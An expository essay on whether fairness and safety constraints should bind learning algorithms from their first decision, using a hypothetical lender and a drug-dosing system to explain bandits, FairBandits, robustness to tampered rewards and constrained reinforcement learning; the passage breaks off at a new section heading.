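# Should ethical constraints bind an AI system while it is still learning

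## How a system learns by acting on people

While many AI systems learn from existing records, others learn by acting on people. A lending program approves a loan, records whether the borrower repays, and adjusts its later approvals. A treatment program assigns a drug, records the patient's results, and adjusts its later prescriptions. Each person's outcome provides data that may help people who come later, but the earliest people are treated when the system's estimates are least accurate. If the people responsible for the system owe others fair and safe treatment, does that duty apply from the first decision, or only after the system has had time to learn?

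Researchers study the simplest form of this situation as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the outcome of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives medical trials as the original application, where the aim is to collect useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Later uses are more often commercial. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) mentions both news recommendation and mobile health.

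### The lender's problem

A hypothetical lender sees three applicants each day, one from each of groups A, B and C, and has money for one loan. Members of group A repay with probability 0.60, those of group B with probability 0.71, and those of group C with probability 0.82. The lender doesn't know these probabilities, and the application forms don't distinguish between members of the same group. A repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0.

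Each group is called an arm, the term for an option in a bandit problem. The lender's policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an applicant on a given day. For example, the policy could be to fund the applicant from group B or to give each applicant a one-in-three chance.

The example is a small version of one in *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), in which a loan officer has sorted applicants into classes and cannot distinguish the people within a class. It leaves out that a real lender waits months or years for an outcome, that repayment rates drift with the economy, and that an application contains information about the individual, which researchers add in what they call contextual bandits. But it keeps the fact that the lender never finds out whether the two people turned away would have repaid. Foster and Rakhlin treat this missing evidence as the defining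 feature of the problem. If the lender learned every applicant's outcome, it could do well by simply choosing the class with the best record so far.

### Why the lender must sometimes fund an applicant who looks worse

Suppose the lender makes one loan to each group and then always funds the group with the best repayment record. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule, and it can go wrong within three loans. The borrower from group C defaults with probability 0.18, which leaves C with a record of zero. Unless the borrowers from A and B both default as well (probability 0.40 × 0.29, or about 0.12), at least one of those groups has a record above zero. That record can never fall to zero, so the lender never funds group C again. The chance of this is 0.18 × 0.88, or about 16%. The true risk that the lender permanently stops funding C is higher, since a run of bad luck later can have the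 same effect.

More lending does not correct the mistake, because the evidence needed is repayment by members of group C, who no longer get loans. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop in loan approvals and criminal risk assessment, where biased early decisions can leave a disadvantaged group with consistently fewer opportunities.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports proofs that the greedy rule still fails with substantial probability when it starts from many samples of each option, rather than a single loan per group. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) prove that, for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns, the rule succeeds in the long run only where knowing the true value of any inferior option would be enough to reveal that it is inferior. The lender's problem does not meet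 this condition, because learning that group B repays 71% of the time does not reveal whether group C does better.

The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it, even when another looks better. A lender who explores will sometimes pass over the applicant with the stronger record. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo observe that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, and that some may think it unfair because later users get most of the benefit.

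### What exploration costs

The usual measure of the cost is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Always funding group C would bring in 0.82 repayments a day on average. Each loan to group A therefore adds 0.22 to the lender's regret and each loan to group B adds 0.11, so that over any number of days

regret = 0.22 × (loans to A) + 0.11 × (loans to B).

A lender who picks an applicant at random every day can expect (0.60 + 0.71 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.71 repayments a day. That is 0.11 a day below the best possible, or 110 repayments over 1,000 days. Regret measures only the lender's losses. When the lender funds group A's applicant, the applicant from group C goes without a loan, and regret does not include that loss.

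Practical rules limit exploration, since nobody would want to lend at random forever. The lender could make 100 loans to each group, losing 33 repayments, and then commit to the group with the best record. Or the lender could follow the record on most days and choose at random on one day in ten, which would lose about 0.011 repayments a day once the records are reliable. Slivkins points out that both schedules explore without regard to the results so far. Even if group A looks hopeless after 50 loans, it will still get as many exploratory loans as group B.

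How much the lender should explore also depends on how long it will be lending. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) study success-or-failure problems like the lender's over a fixed period in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*. They keep the greedy rule but add imaginary results to each record. If every group starts with five imaginary repaid loans, a default on the first real loan leaves group C with a score of 5/6, or 0.83. The scores of groups A and B will both eventually fall below that, and the lender will return to C. Adding more imaginary results makes a permanent mistake rarer but slows early learning. In their simulations, well-tuned rules of this type matched or beat leading algorithms. They argue that removing the remaining risk of a permanent mistake takes continued exploration, which over a short period can lose more than the mistakes it prevents would.

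### How an optimistic algorithm chooses

A better way to ration exploration is to concentrate it on the groups the lender has little evidence about. To do this, the lender needs a confidence interval for each group, a range around the observed repayment rate that contains the true rate with high probability. In Slivkins's textbook version, the range is the observed rate plus or minus √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of days in the run and n is the number of loans the group has had so far. Quadrupling the number of loans therefore halves the width of the range.

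The standard algorithm that uses these ranges is UCB (upper confidence bound). Each day it funds the group whose range has the highest upper end. This amounts to treating every group as if it were as good as the evidence allows, then picking the best.

Say that after 240 days group B has repaid 120 of 160 loans (0.75), group C has repaid 28 of 40 (0.70), and group A has repaid 24 of 40 (0.60). Suppose the margin of error for group B is 0.10. Groups A and C have had a quarter as many loans, so their margins are 0.20. The upper ends are then 0.80 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.90 for C, and UCB funds the applicant from group C, although B has the better record. (Slivkins's formula is more cautious and gives wider margins all round, but over a run of 1,000 days it leads to the same choice.)

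Here the optimism happens to favour the group that really is best, but it could also favour the worst. If group A had received only 10 loans and repaid 6 of them, its margin would be 0.40 and its upper end 1.00, so the loan would go to the applicant least likely to repay.

Foster and Rakhlin explain why the method still works. If the optimistic choice is good, the lender has lost little. If it is bad, the group's range must have been wide, and the loan narrows it, so the same error cannot recur very often. In the worst case, UCB's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. The schedules that ignore results do worse. If the lender keeps choosing at random on one day in ten, the loss of about 0.011 a day never goes away, and regret grows in proportion to the number of days. The lender can avoid this by fitting the schedule to the length of the run, using more trial loans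 at the start or a smaller share of random days when the run is longer. Regret then grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the number of days. Making the run a thousand times longer multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by about 32 under UCB and by about 100 under a fitted schedule. The average loss per day shrinks towards zero under both, but not under the greedy rule, because in some runs the lender shuts out group C for good.

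As the evidence builds up, loans to groups A and B become rare and the lender's behaviour settles. Convergence is the point after which further data no longer materially change the system's choices. A system can converge on the wrong choices, as when the unlucky greedy lender permanently abandons group C after three loans. Not every system converges. A chatbot whose developer keeps updating it from its conversations with users, a practice called online fine-tuning, may keep changing for as long as people use it.

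### Three strengths of constraint

Regret counts every decision in the run. Foster and Rakhlin recommend it for medicine because it reflects the quality of all the treatments given, not just the last one. Another measure, which Slivkins also describes, grades only the algorithm's best guess at the end, however many poor choices went into it. An ethical limit on a learning system can likewise apply to every decision or only to the final result, and there is one option in between.

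An invented rule will show the difference. Suppose the lender must give every group at least a one-in-ten chance of a loan. (Whether that is a good rule doesn't matter here.)

Applied to every decision, the rule requires each day's policy to give each applicant a chance of at least 0.10. UCB violates it on the first day and nearly every day after, because it gives one applicant a chance of 1 and the others 0, except when it breaks a tie at random. Work on safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward while keeping them within limits, uses the same idea. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls such limits instantaneous and gives the example of a robot arm whose motors must never exceed a certain force, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. In the fairness literature, *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023)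 uses the term "anytime fairness" for a standard that applies at every point in time.

If the rule applies to the average over the whole run, each group must receive at least 100 of the 1,000 loans. The lender could then refuse group A for 900 days and lend only to group A for the last 100. *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making* (2024) defines a constraint of this type, which allows breaches at particular moments as long as fairness holds over the whole period. *Towards Responsible AI* points out that a system can pass such a test up to the last decision it covers and then act with bias, and proposes repeating the test at regular intervals.

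If the rule applies only to the final policy, it covers only how the lender chooses after learning ends. Group A might have received almost no loans before then. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between methods. Some require every intermediate policy to be safe during training, while others allow unsafe ones as long as the system converges on a safe policy.

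A lender who meets the rule every day will also meet it on average, at least in expectation, and in the final policy. But meeting it on average does not guarantee meeting it in the final policy, or the reverse. A lender could give group A its 100 loans early and then settle on a policy that shuts the group out, or could neglect group A for 950 days and then settle on a policy that treats it properly. The standard constraint in safe reinforcement learning, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, limits the total harm that a policy can be expected to cause over time. This limit applies to what a single policy would do if the system kept to it, not to the average over the run. A system can therefore end up with a policy that satisfies the limit after trying several that exceeded it.

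### Whose duty it is, and three views of it

The duties belong to the people who build and run a lending program, not to the program, so "binding the system" means that they build those duties into how it learns. For example, Joseph and colleagues alter the UCB algorithm so that groups whose confidence intervals overlap get equal chances of a loan. Their aim is what later work calls meritocratic fairness, the rule that a worse candidate never gets a higher chance of selection than a better one. Engineers can also put a filter between a learning system and the world to block or correct forbidden actions before they take effect. A lender who inspected only the finished policy would leave the program unconstrained while it learned.

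There are three main views in the debate about what builders and operators owe. On the every-decision view, the constraint applies to each decision from the first. On the end-result view, it applies to the learned policy, or to the average over the whole run. On the evidence-relative view, the duty always holds, but what it requires depends on the evidence at the time. Similarly, doctors may assign patients to one of two drugs at random while experts remain uncertain or divided about which is better, a condition called clinical equipoise.

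## The case for fairness in every decision

Joseph and colleagues, whose loan officer was the model for the lender above, give the most developed argument for binding a learner from its first decision. They start from the moral judgement that it is unfair to prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one for a loan, a job or a college place, and they apply it even when the learner cannot yet tell who is more qualified.

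### The rule

Joseph and colleagues turn this judgement into a condition they call δ-fairness. An algorithm is δ-fair if, whatever the true averages of the arms may be, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of arms i and j:

the chance of choosing i is higher than the chance of choosing j only if μᵢ > μⱼ.

Here μᵢ is the true mean reward of arm i, which for the lender is a group's true repayment rate. The lender picks δ in advance. If δ is 0.05, the probability of even one breach in the whole run is at most 5%.

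The condition concerns applicants' chances before the choice, not who gets the money. It requires the lender to treat equally good groups identically, because neither has the higher mean, but it never requires the lender to favour the better group. A lender who always drew lots would comply, and so would one who somehow knew the repayment rates and funded group C every day.

A lender who already knows the rates can obey the rule without losing anything, so the conflict arises only while the lender is learning them. The greedy lender breaks the rule by misjudging which group is best, and UCB breaks it by favouring groups it has little data on. UCB sometimes favours the best group, but it still isn't δ-fair, because the condition has to hold whatever the true rates are. Joseph and colleagues prove that on some problems every δ-fair algorithm learns more slowly than UCB, and that the delay depends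 on how often a learner allowed to make only confident predictions would have to answer "I don't know".

The rule protects individuals rather than group averages. In the fuller version of the problem, the lender also sees each applicant's file, and each group has its own unknown formula relating the file to the chance of repayment. The lender may give group A fewer loans than group C without breaking the rule if A's members repay less often overall. But on a day when A's applicant is at least as creditworthy as C's, the lender must not favour C's. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with statistical parity, the rule that each group should receive loans at the same rate. Parity conflicts with accurate lending where groups really differ in repayment. It also fails to protect individuals, since a lender could fill a group's quota with its weaker applicants and refuse its stronger ones.

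### Counting people instead of rounds

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) argue in a follow-up, *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, that a rule permits too much if it only requires the share of unfair rounds to be small, rather than requiring fairness in every round. A good learning algorithm will meet this more lenient rule sooner or later.

The share of an algorithm's decisions that are unfair can shrink while the number of people treated unfairly keeps growing. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 unfair decisions in its first 10,000 and 1,000 in its first million. The share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, and it will approach zero if the pattern continues. But ten times as many people have lost out to someone less qualified, and the lower percentage doesn't benefit any of them.

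The small share may also fall on the same people every time. Joseph and colleagues imagine an algorithm that always prefers less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists. If that comparison is rare, the algorithm passes the lenient test even though it discriminates against the scientists every time. A rule that binds in every round forbids this.

They measured the problem in a simulation, reported in the paper's supplement. In each of 10,000 rounds, a version of UCB considered ten candidates, each described by two numbers. It could select any number of them, and it selected everyone whose quality, estimated optimistically, was above zero. A candidate counted as mistreated if the algorithm rejected them but selected someone of lower expected quality in the same round. On average over 100 runs, UCB mistreated nearly 400 of the 100,000 candidates, or about 0.4%, so a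 test of the average would barely detect the problem.

In a further simulation, between 80% and 95% of the candidates came from a majority whose two features always matched, while the features of the minority varied independently. Contrary to what the argument about small populations would suggest, UCB mistreated members of the majority significantly more often, because it favors the people it has the least data on. Joseph and colleagues reply that the majority in a set of records can be the group with the history of ill-treatment, as may happen in criminal sentencing. That is a fair point, but although the lenient rule would allow discrimination against a small population, this experiment did not find it.

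Opponents of the rule have better evidence in a hiring study by Li and colleagues, described in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022). A UCB-type algorithm decided whom to interview from 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. It more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, and the quality of the selected group also rose. Conventional algorithms trained on past records improved hiring rates too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The UCB-type algorithm achieved its result by favouring applicants it was unsure about, which δ-fairness prohibits. The figures describe the make-up of the selected group, so they can't show how many better applicants lost a place to worse ones. But the result does show that breaking the rule can help people whom a cautious employer would have kept ignoring. A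 lottery among applicants whom the firm could not yet tell apart might also have helped them, without favouring anyone for being unfamiliar, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### How FairBandits keeps the rule

Drawing lots is fair, and so is choosing the best group once it is known. The difficulty lies in moving from one to the other without an unfair step on the way. Joseph and colleagues do this with an algorithm named FairBandits, which uses the same kind of confidence interval as UCB. At the start every group is in the running and every range extends from 0 to 1. Each day the algorithm then takes these steps:

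1. Among the groups still in the running, find the one whose range has the highest upper end.
2. Link every two groups whose ranges overlap. Groups count as chained if a series of links connects them, even when their own ranges lie far apart.
3. Keep the groups chained to the one from step 1. These form the active set. Drop the others for good.
4. Pick one active group at random, with equal chances, fund its applicant, and use the outcome to update that group's range.

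On a given day, the ranges might be 0.50 to 0.70 for group A, 0.62 to 0.80 for group B and 0.75 to 0.90 for group C. Group C has the highest upper end. Its range overlaps with B's between 0.75 and 0.80, and B's overlaps with A's between 0.62 and 0.70. All three groups therefore belong to one chain, and each applicant gets a one-in-three chance.

The lender gives A and C the same chance, even though their ranges don't touch and it already has good evidence that C is better. It does this because group B's range overlaps both. If the lender drops A and keeps B, it favours B over A, when A might repay at 0.69 and B at 0.63. If it gives C a better chance than B, it may also be wrong, since B could be at 0.79 and C at 0.76. B must therefore have the same chance as A and the same chance as C, so A and C must have the same chance too.

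A learner choosing among three or more options can know that one isn't the best without knowing how it compares with the rest. This problem doesn't arise with two options because, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, once the learner knows that one is inferior, the other must be the best.

More loans narrow the ranges. Suppose they reach 0.57 to 0.63 for A, 0.68 to 0.74 for B and 0.79 to 0.85 for C. The ranges no longer overlap, so the chain is broken and the lender funds only group C. (If only A's range had separated, B and C would each have had a one-in-two chance.) A and B never return to the active set, which is safe as long as repayment rates don't change.

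To prove that FairBandits is δ-fair, suppose that every range contains the true rate on every day. The range of a group outside the chain overlaps with none of the ranges in it, and can't lie above them, because the chain contains the highest upper end. It must therefore lie wholly below them, so the excluded group's true rate is lower than that of any active group. The algorithm gives members of active groups equal chances and favours them only over members of excluded groups, who are worse risks.

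It remains to make sure that the ranges are right throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. After day t, FairBandits sets the range of the group it has just funded to the observed rate plus or minus

√( ln(π²(t + 1)² / 3δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of loans that group has had. The term with t is there because a lender who checks a range thousands of times has thousands of opportunities to be misled. It makes the permitted risk of error shrink with the square of the day number, so that the risks add up to less than δ however long the run lasts. With δ = 0.05, a group that has had 1,000 of the first 3,000 loans has a margin of about 0.10, roughly the stage at which all three applicants in the example still shared the lottery.

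### Several places and no group labels

The example of a lender with one loan and exactly one applicant from each known group simplifies the problem. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the original rule assumes a known set of groups, each with its own link between an applicant's features and the expected reward. Joseph and colleagues later removed that assumption. They call the resulting rule weakly meritocratic fairness, and it applies the same condition to everyone who applies in a round, whatever their group. The word "weakly" fits because the rule still doesn't require the learner to favour the better candidate.

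The algorithm for this setting, RidgeFair, estimates a single formula for everyone. It assumes that a person's quality is a weighted sum of the features in their file, such as income and years in work, and learns the weights from past outcomes. It gives each applicant a range around their predicted quality. The range is wide if the file is unlike those of earlier borrowers, because the records then provide little evidence of how the applicant will turn out.

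To fill several places, RidgeFair first takes the applicant with the highest upper end and everyone chained to that applicant. If there are enough places for the whole chain, everyone in it gets one, and the algorithm moves to the next chain down if any places are left. If there are too few, it fills the remaining places by lottery within the chain and stops. For example, with three loans and six applicants, the top two might form one chain and the next three another, with the last applicant alone below them. The top two would each get a loan, the next three would each have a one-in-three chance of the last loan, and the sixth would have no chance. A variant of the algorithm leaves places empty when even an optimistic estimate puts the remaining applicants below zero.

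Giving up group labels has a drawback that Joseph and colleagues identified when they still used such labels. A college degree may predict creditworthiness well in the general population but poorly in a group whose members mostly grew up with little money, where employment history is a better predictor. A single formula could then reject highly creditworthy people because they did not go to college. RidgeFair avoids this only if the features in the file let the formula account for the difference.

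### What the lottery does to the best applicant

While the lender's three groups remain chained, the applicant from group C loses on two days out of three. When A's applicant wins, B's and C's both lose to someone worse, and when B's applicant wins, only C's does. So although the algorithm has a proof of fairness, an average of one applicant a day loses to a worse candidate.

These applicants are mistreated by the simulation's measure, which counted people turned down while someone worse got in. The simulation didn't show this because its learner had no limit on places. A fair learner with no limit can select everyone it isn't sure about, so it doesn't need to turn good candidates away. A lender with one loan has to refuse two people every day, and no policy can guarantee the best applicant the loan before the lender knows who that is.

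A defender of the rule has to say that the wrong lies in applicants' chances rather than in who gets the loan. This has some force, because an applicant who loses a fair draw has lost to luck, and nobody has ranked them below a person who deserved the loan less. UCB can do exactly that when it favours a less familiar group. But the defence is strongest when the lender doesn't know which applicant is better. In the chained example, the lender had strong evidence that C was better than A, and gave them equal chances only because it could not rank B against either. C's applicant might reasonably ask why uncertainty about somebody else should lower their chances.

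*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) makes the related point that the fairness rule allows a random choice even when one group is much better than another. The rule never requires the lender to stop choosing at random. FairBandits stops doing so because its designers also want to keep regret low, so the best applicants eventually gain an advantage because the lender wants to be repaid, not because of the fairness rule.

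Liu and colleagues also object that once the lottery ends, the rule is too generous to the winner. A group that is only slightly better on average can then receive every loan, although many of its members will do worse than members of the other groups would have done. They propose a rule called calibrated fairness, which chooses each arm with the probability that it would turn out best if the learner could try them all. In their example, one arm always yields 1, and the other yields 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average (1.0 against 0.8), so meritocratic fairness permits choosing it every time, while calibrated fairness chooses it 60% of the time. For the lender, if outcomes are independent and ties are broken at random, calibrated fairness would permanently set the chances of receiving each loan at about 26% for group A, 33% for B and 41% for C.

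Some researchers now call a rule of this second type "meritocratic fairness". *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) defines it as giving each option a chance of being chosen in proportion to its merit. If merit is the repayment rate, group A's applicant would keep a 28% chance even after the lender knew all the rates, whereas Joseph and colleagues would let the lender reduce that chance to zero.

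Joseph and colleagues present weakly meritocratic fairness as a minimal guarantee that others can add to, which answers the complaint that it demands too little. Its modest demands also suit the every-decision view, because a constraint can bind from the first decision only if some policy is sure to satisfy it before any evidence has come in. Giving every applicant an equal chance satisfies weakly meritocratic fairness, but no policy is sure to satisfy calibrated fairness at that stage, because the required chances depend on the rates the lender is trying to learn. The more a fairness rule relies on accurate knowledge of applicants, the less it can require at the start. Liu and colleagues accept that a learner can't meet their calibrated standard exactly while it is learning, so they measure how far it falls short over the run.

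### Merit as whatever the lender measures

So far, "better" has meant a higher expected reward, and the reward is whatever the learner records. Earlier work on treating similar people similarly needed somebody to supply a measure of how similar two people are. Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by using expected reward, which needs no further argument but makes a moral claim depend on a commercial quantity.

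The title of the follow-up refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects wherever in society they start. A repayment rate is not the same as talent. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) describes groups that score lower because they had less money and so acquired fewer skills. An equally talented person with worse schooling then counts as the worse candidate, and δ-fairness permits the learner to refuse them every time. The paper also mentions a university choosing among researchers from different disciplines, where citation counts vary so much by subject that comparing them directly makes no sense.

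Grazzi and colleagues instead compare each candidate with others in the same group. An applicant who is a better risk than 90% of group A would rank above one who is a better risk than 70% of group C, even if the second is more likely to repay. Like calibrated fairness, this rule can't be guaranteed from the start, because the learner must first discover both the formula for quality and the spread of quality within each group. Grazzi and colleagues state that no learned policy can satisfy the rule in every round, but they prove that the average shortfall per round goes to zero in the long run.

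Rewards also usually reflect only immediate results. A loan that helps a borrower build a credit record is scored 1 or 0 like any other. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* reports a 2017 extension that forbids the learner to favour an action with a lower long-term reward. A defender of fairness in every decision can therefore answer this objection by redefining the reward to include later effects, provided someone can estimate them.

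Faulty measurement does more damage. Suppose a clerical fault makes the lender record one in five of group C's repayments as defaults. C's recorded rate settles at 0.82 × 0.8, or about 0.66, below group B's 0.71. FairBandits will run its lottery until the ranges separate, then fund group B from then on. More data only strengthen the evidence for the wrong choice. Applicants from group C, who really are the best risks, never get another loan, even though the proof still holds for the recorded rates.

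Joseph and colleagues don't promise to correct for biased data. To support rewarding merit, they cite the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which allows employers to rely on tests that are "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance". Under that decision, the employer must show that the test is a good one. δ-fairness assumes this has already been shown, so a lender who relies on it still owes applicants some evidence that the records are sound.

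### When someone tampers with the records

People who could gain from an algorithm's choices may also try to influence what it learns. Zhang and Wang study platforms that learn which video creator, seller or worker to put forward, where participants can manipulate clicks and ratings. They begin by extending Joseph and colleagues' requirement of fair chances from the applicants who appear in each round to every applicant who could appear, so that unfairness can't build up in rare types of case.

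They then show that a little tampering can defeat such a guarantee. Suppose groups B and C repay at the same rate, but someone enters a few false defaults against B early on. If B's range falls entirely below C's, the algorithm permanently stops making the loans to B that would expose the error. The lender loses no money, because C is just as good, so the error does not show up as regret. Zhang and Wang prove a result of this kind for one of their own fair algorithms. An attacker can make the algorithm unfair in a fixed fraction of all rounds, without changing how fast regret grows, by altering the recorded rewards by a total that grows far more slowly than the number of rounds. Where one option is better than the others, an attack of similar size can cause both lasting unfairness and heavy losses.

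Their remedy is to require more evidence before favouring anyone. When quality is a weighted sum of features, the robust algorithm lengthens the opening lottery in proportion to the total tampering it must withstand. It also requires a wider gap between two options before favouring one. The extra margin shrinks over the rounds, because a fixed amount of false data matters less in a larger record. Over T rounds, these changes restore fairness with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Regret rises in proportion to the amount of tampering, and Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid an increase of that order.

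In one of their simulations, an attacker with a total budget of 200 could lower the recorded rewards of five out of ten options over 10,000 rounds. The ordinary fair algorithm had high regret and made many unfair decisions, while the robust one did much better on both measures. They found a similar pattern when the algorithms assigned 6,497 real wines to three imaginary sales agents, with profits computed from the wines' quality scores.

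The robust algorithm needs to know in advance how much tampering to expect, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown amount to future research. The algorithm is also better suited to an attacker who can do only limited tampering than to a lender who keeps making the same error. The clerical fault in the earlier example removes an average of 0.16 from the record of every loan to group C, about 164 over 1,000 loans, and it continues for as long as the lender makes loans. To withstand an error that grows in step with the records, the algorithm would in effect have to draw lots forever. A lender in that position needs evidence from outside the records, such as an audit of the payments.

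## The case for safety in every decision

A lender who knows nothing about the applicants can still begin fairly by drawing lots. A system that chooses drug doses can't safely begin by picking untested doses at random, because some patients could receive a toxic one. Its builders must already know a safe way to choose doses if the system is to stay within a limit on harm from the first patient onward.

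Supporters of the every-decision view think the limit should bind from the start, since nothing the system learns later will undo an injury. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. They do not want surgical robots to learn by trying every possible behaviour. Research on drug trials had a similar gap. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) notes that earlier bandit designs left out the toxicity limit, although it is essential in real phase I trials, which are often the first tests of a drug in people.

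### Keeping harm separate from reward

If builders subtract a penalty for every injury from the system's reward, a large enough benefit can outweigh any injury. Researchers who want a firm limit usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The system observes a state, such as a patient's test results, and takes an action, such as giving a dose. The action brings a reward, such as relief of symptoms, and leads to a new state with probabilities the system doesn't know. It also brings a separate measure of harm, called a cost, such as 1 for a serious side effect and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a fresh start, such as one patient's course of treatment.

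For a policy π, let R(π) be the total reward it can be expected to produce in an episode, and C(π) the total cost. With a limit of τ, the task is to

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ τ.

Kushwaha and colleagues add that the best policy may have to choose actions partly at random, because a mixture of actions can sometimes meet several limits exactly, even when no fixed choice would.

The formula leaves open when the limit applies. Many methods put a price on harm, deduct it from the reward, and raise the price whenever the current policy exceeds the limit. They can arrive at a safe policy, but the price goes up only after a breach. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, require instead that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

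C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every episode k,

where πₖ is the policy the system follows in episode k. This is the every-decision view applied to harm, with one qualification. It limits the harm a policy can be expected to cause, not the harm any one patient suffers.

### Optimism about benefits, pessimism about harm

The standard method starts from a baseline policy, which is a policy already known to satisfy the constraint. Liu and colleagues need a strictly safe baseline, whose cost c₀ is below the limit. Their system then takes these steps:

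1. Follow the baseline and record the rewards, costs and changes of state.
2. Estimate the baseline's cost from these records and add a margin of error. Keep to the baseline until this pessimistic estimate is less than halfway from c₀ to τ.
3. Once it is, permit every policy whose pessimistic cost is no higher than τ.
4. Follow the permitted policy with the highest reward, estimated optimistically as in UCB. Update the records and check again from step 2.

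As long as the margins of error are right, a permitted policy's true cost can't be higher than its pessimistic cost, so it stays within the limit. The permitted set starts small because it leaves out safe policies that the system can't yet show to be safe. As the system tries the less familiar policies in the set, the margins narrow and more policies qualify.

For a while, the pessimistic estimates may rule out even the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues compensate by making the reward estimates more optimistic than UCB would, especially when the baseline's cost is close to the limit.

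Two papers from October 2026 let the system try a policy before it can show that the policy is safe. They are *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). At the start of each episode, the system chooses at random between the baseline and the new policy, then follows its choice to the end. If the new policy's pessimistic cost w is above the limit, the system may choose it with a probability of at most

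(τ − c₀) / (w − c₀).

The expected cost, taken before the random choice, is then at most τ even if the new policy is as bad as w.

### When a new dose becomes permissible

Suppose a hospital's dosing system gives each patient one dose of a drug and must keep the rate of serious adverse events at or below 10%. The hospital knows from long use that the standard dose causes such an event in 5% of patients. A higher dose might work better, but nobody knows how often it causes serious adverse events.

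Before anyone has taken the new dose, the pessimistic estimate of its adverse event rate is 100%. The system may therefore give it with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. If the new dose harmed everyone who took it, the overall rate would be 0.053 × 100% + 0.947 × 5%, or 10%.

Once there are results, the pessimistic estimate is the observed rate plus a margin of error. For a run of 10,000 patients and a permitted risk of error of 5%, Li and colleagues' formula gives a margin of roughly √(7/n) after n patients have taken the new dose. If the observed rate stays at 4%, the permitted share grows as follows:

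| Patients given the new dose | Adverse events | Pessimistic rate | Largest permitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 56.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| 400 | 16 | 17.2% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 12.4% | 67.9% |
| 1,950 | 78 | just under 10% | 100% |

After about 1,950 patients have taken the new dose, the system is allowed to give it to everyone. If the system has always given the new dose to the largest share of patients allowed, it will have treated about 4,100 patients by then. The new dose may have been safer all along, but the system had to rule out luck as the explanation for the early results.

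Under the 2021 rule, none of the 10,000 patients would have received the new dose. The rule requires the system to confirm first, from its own data, that the standard dose is safe, by bringing the pessimistic estimate below 7.5%. That would take 11,200 patients, even with the margins used here, which are narrower than Liu and colleagues' own.

### What researchers have proved

Before 2021, the leading algorithms with guarantees for this problem allowed total constraint violations to grow with the square root of the number of episodes. One earlier algorithm avoided violations, but only if the learner already knew how actions change the state. Liu and colleagues removed that condition. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their system follows a safe policy in every episode, while its regret still grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The theorem assumes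 a finite number of states and actions, a fresh start for each episode, observable costs, and a strictly safe baseline.

Their method needs more computation as the number of states grows, and a realistic patient record has vastly many. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating long-run reward and harm as weighted sums of known features. For problems with a single constraint, the paper proves that every episode's policy stays within the limit. The system returns to the baseline only when its estimate of the baseline's safety is too uncertain. In a simpler bandit version, the paper shows that the number of such returns grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

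Kitamura and colleagues apply their safety limit to the total over an episode, because a limit on each moment can be too cautious. For example, a drone can safely use a lot of energy briefly, as long as it doesn't drain the battery. Li and colleagues prove a zero-violation guarantee for both kinds of limit, in problems with several competing goals such as speed and energy use. The guarantee covers every policy the system follows while learning, as well as the final one.

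Zuo and Stradi allow the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the probabilities of the costs must stay the same. Their system also first looks for a safer baseline. If the hospital found that a half dose caused adverse events in only 2% of patients, the system could start by giving an untested dose to 8.2% of patients instead of 5.3%. Zuo and Stradi prove that the search stays within the limit throughout and finds a policy whose gap below the limit is at least half the largest possible.

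### Safe training on human judgements

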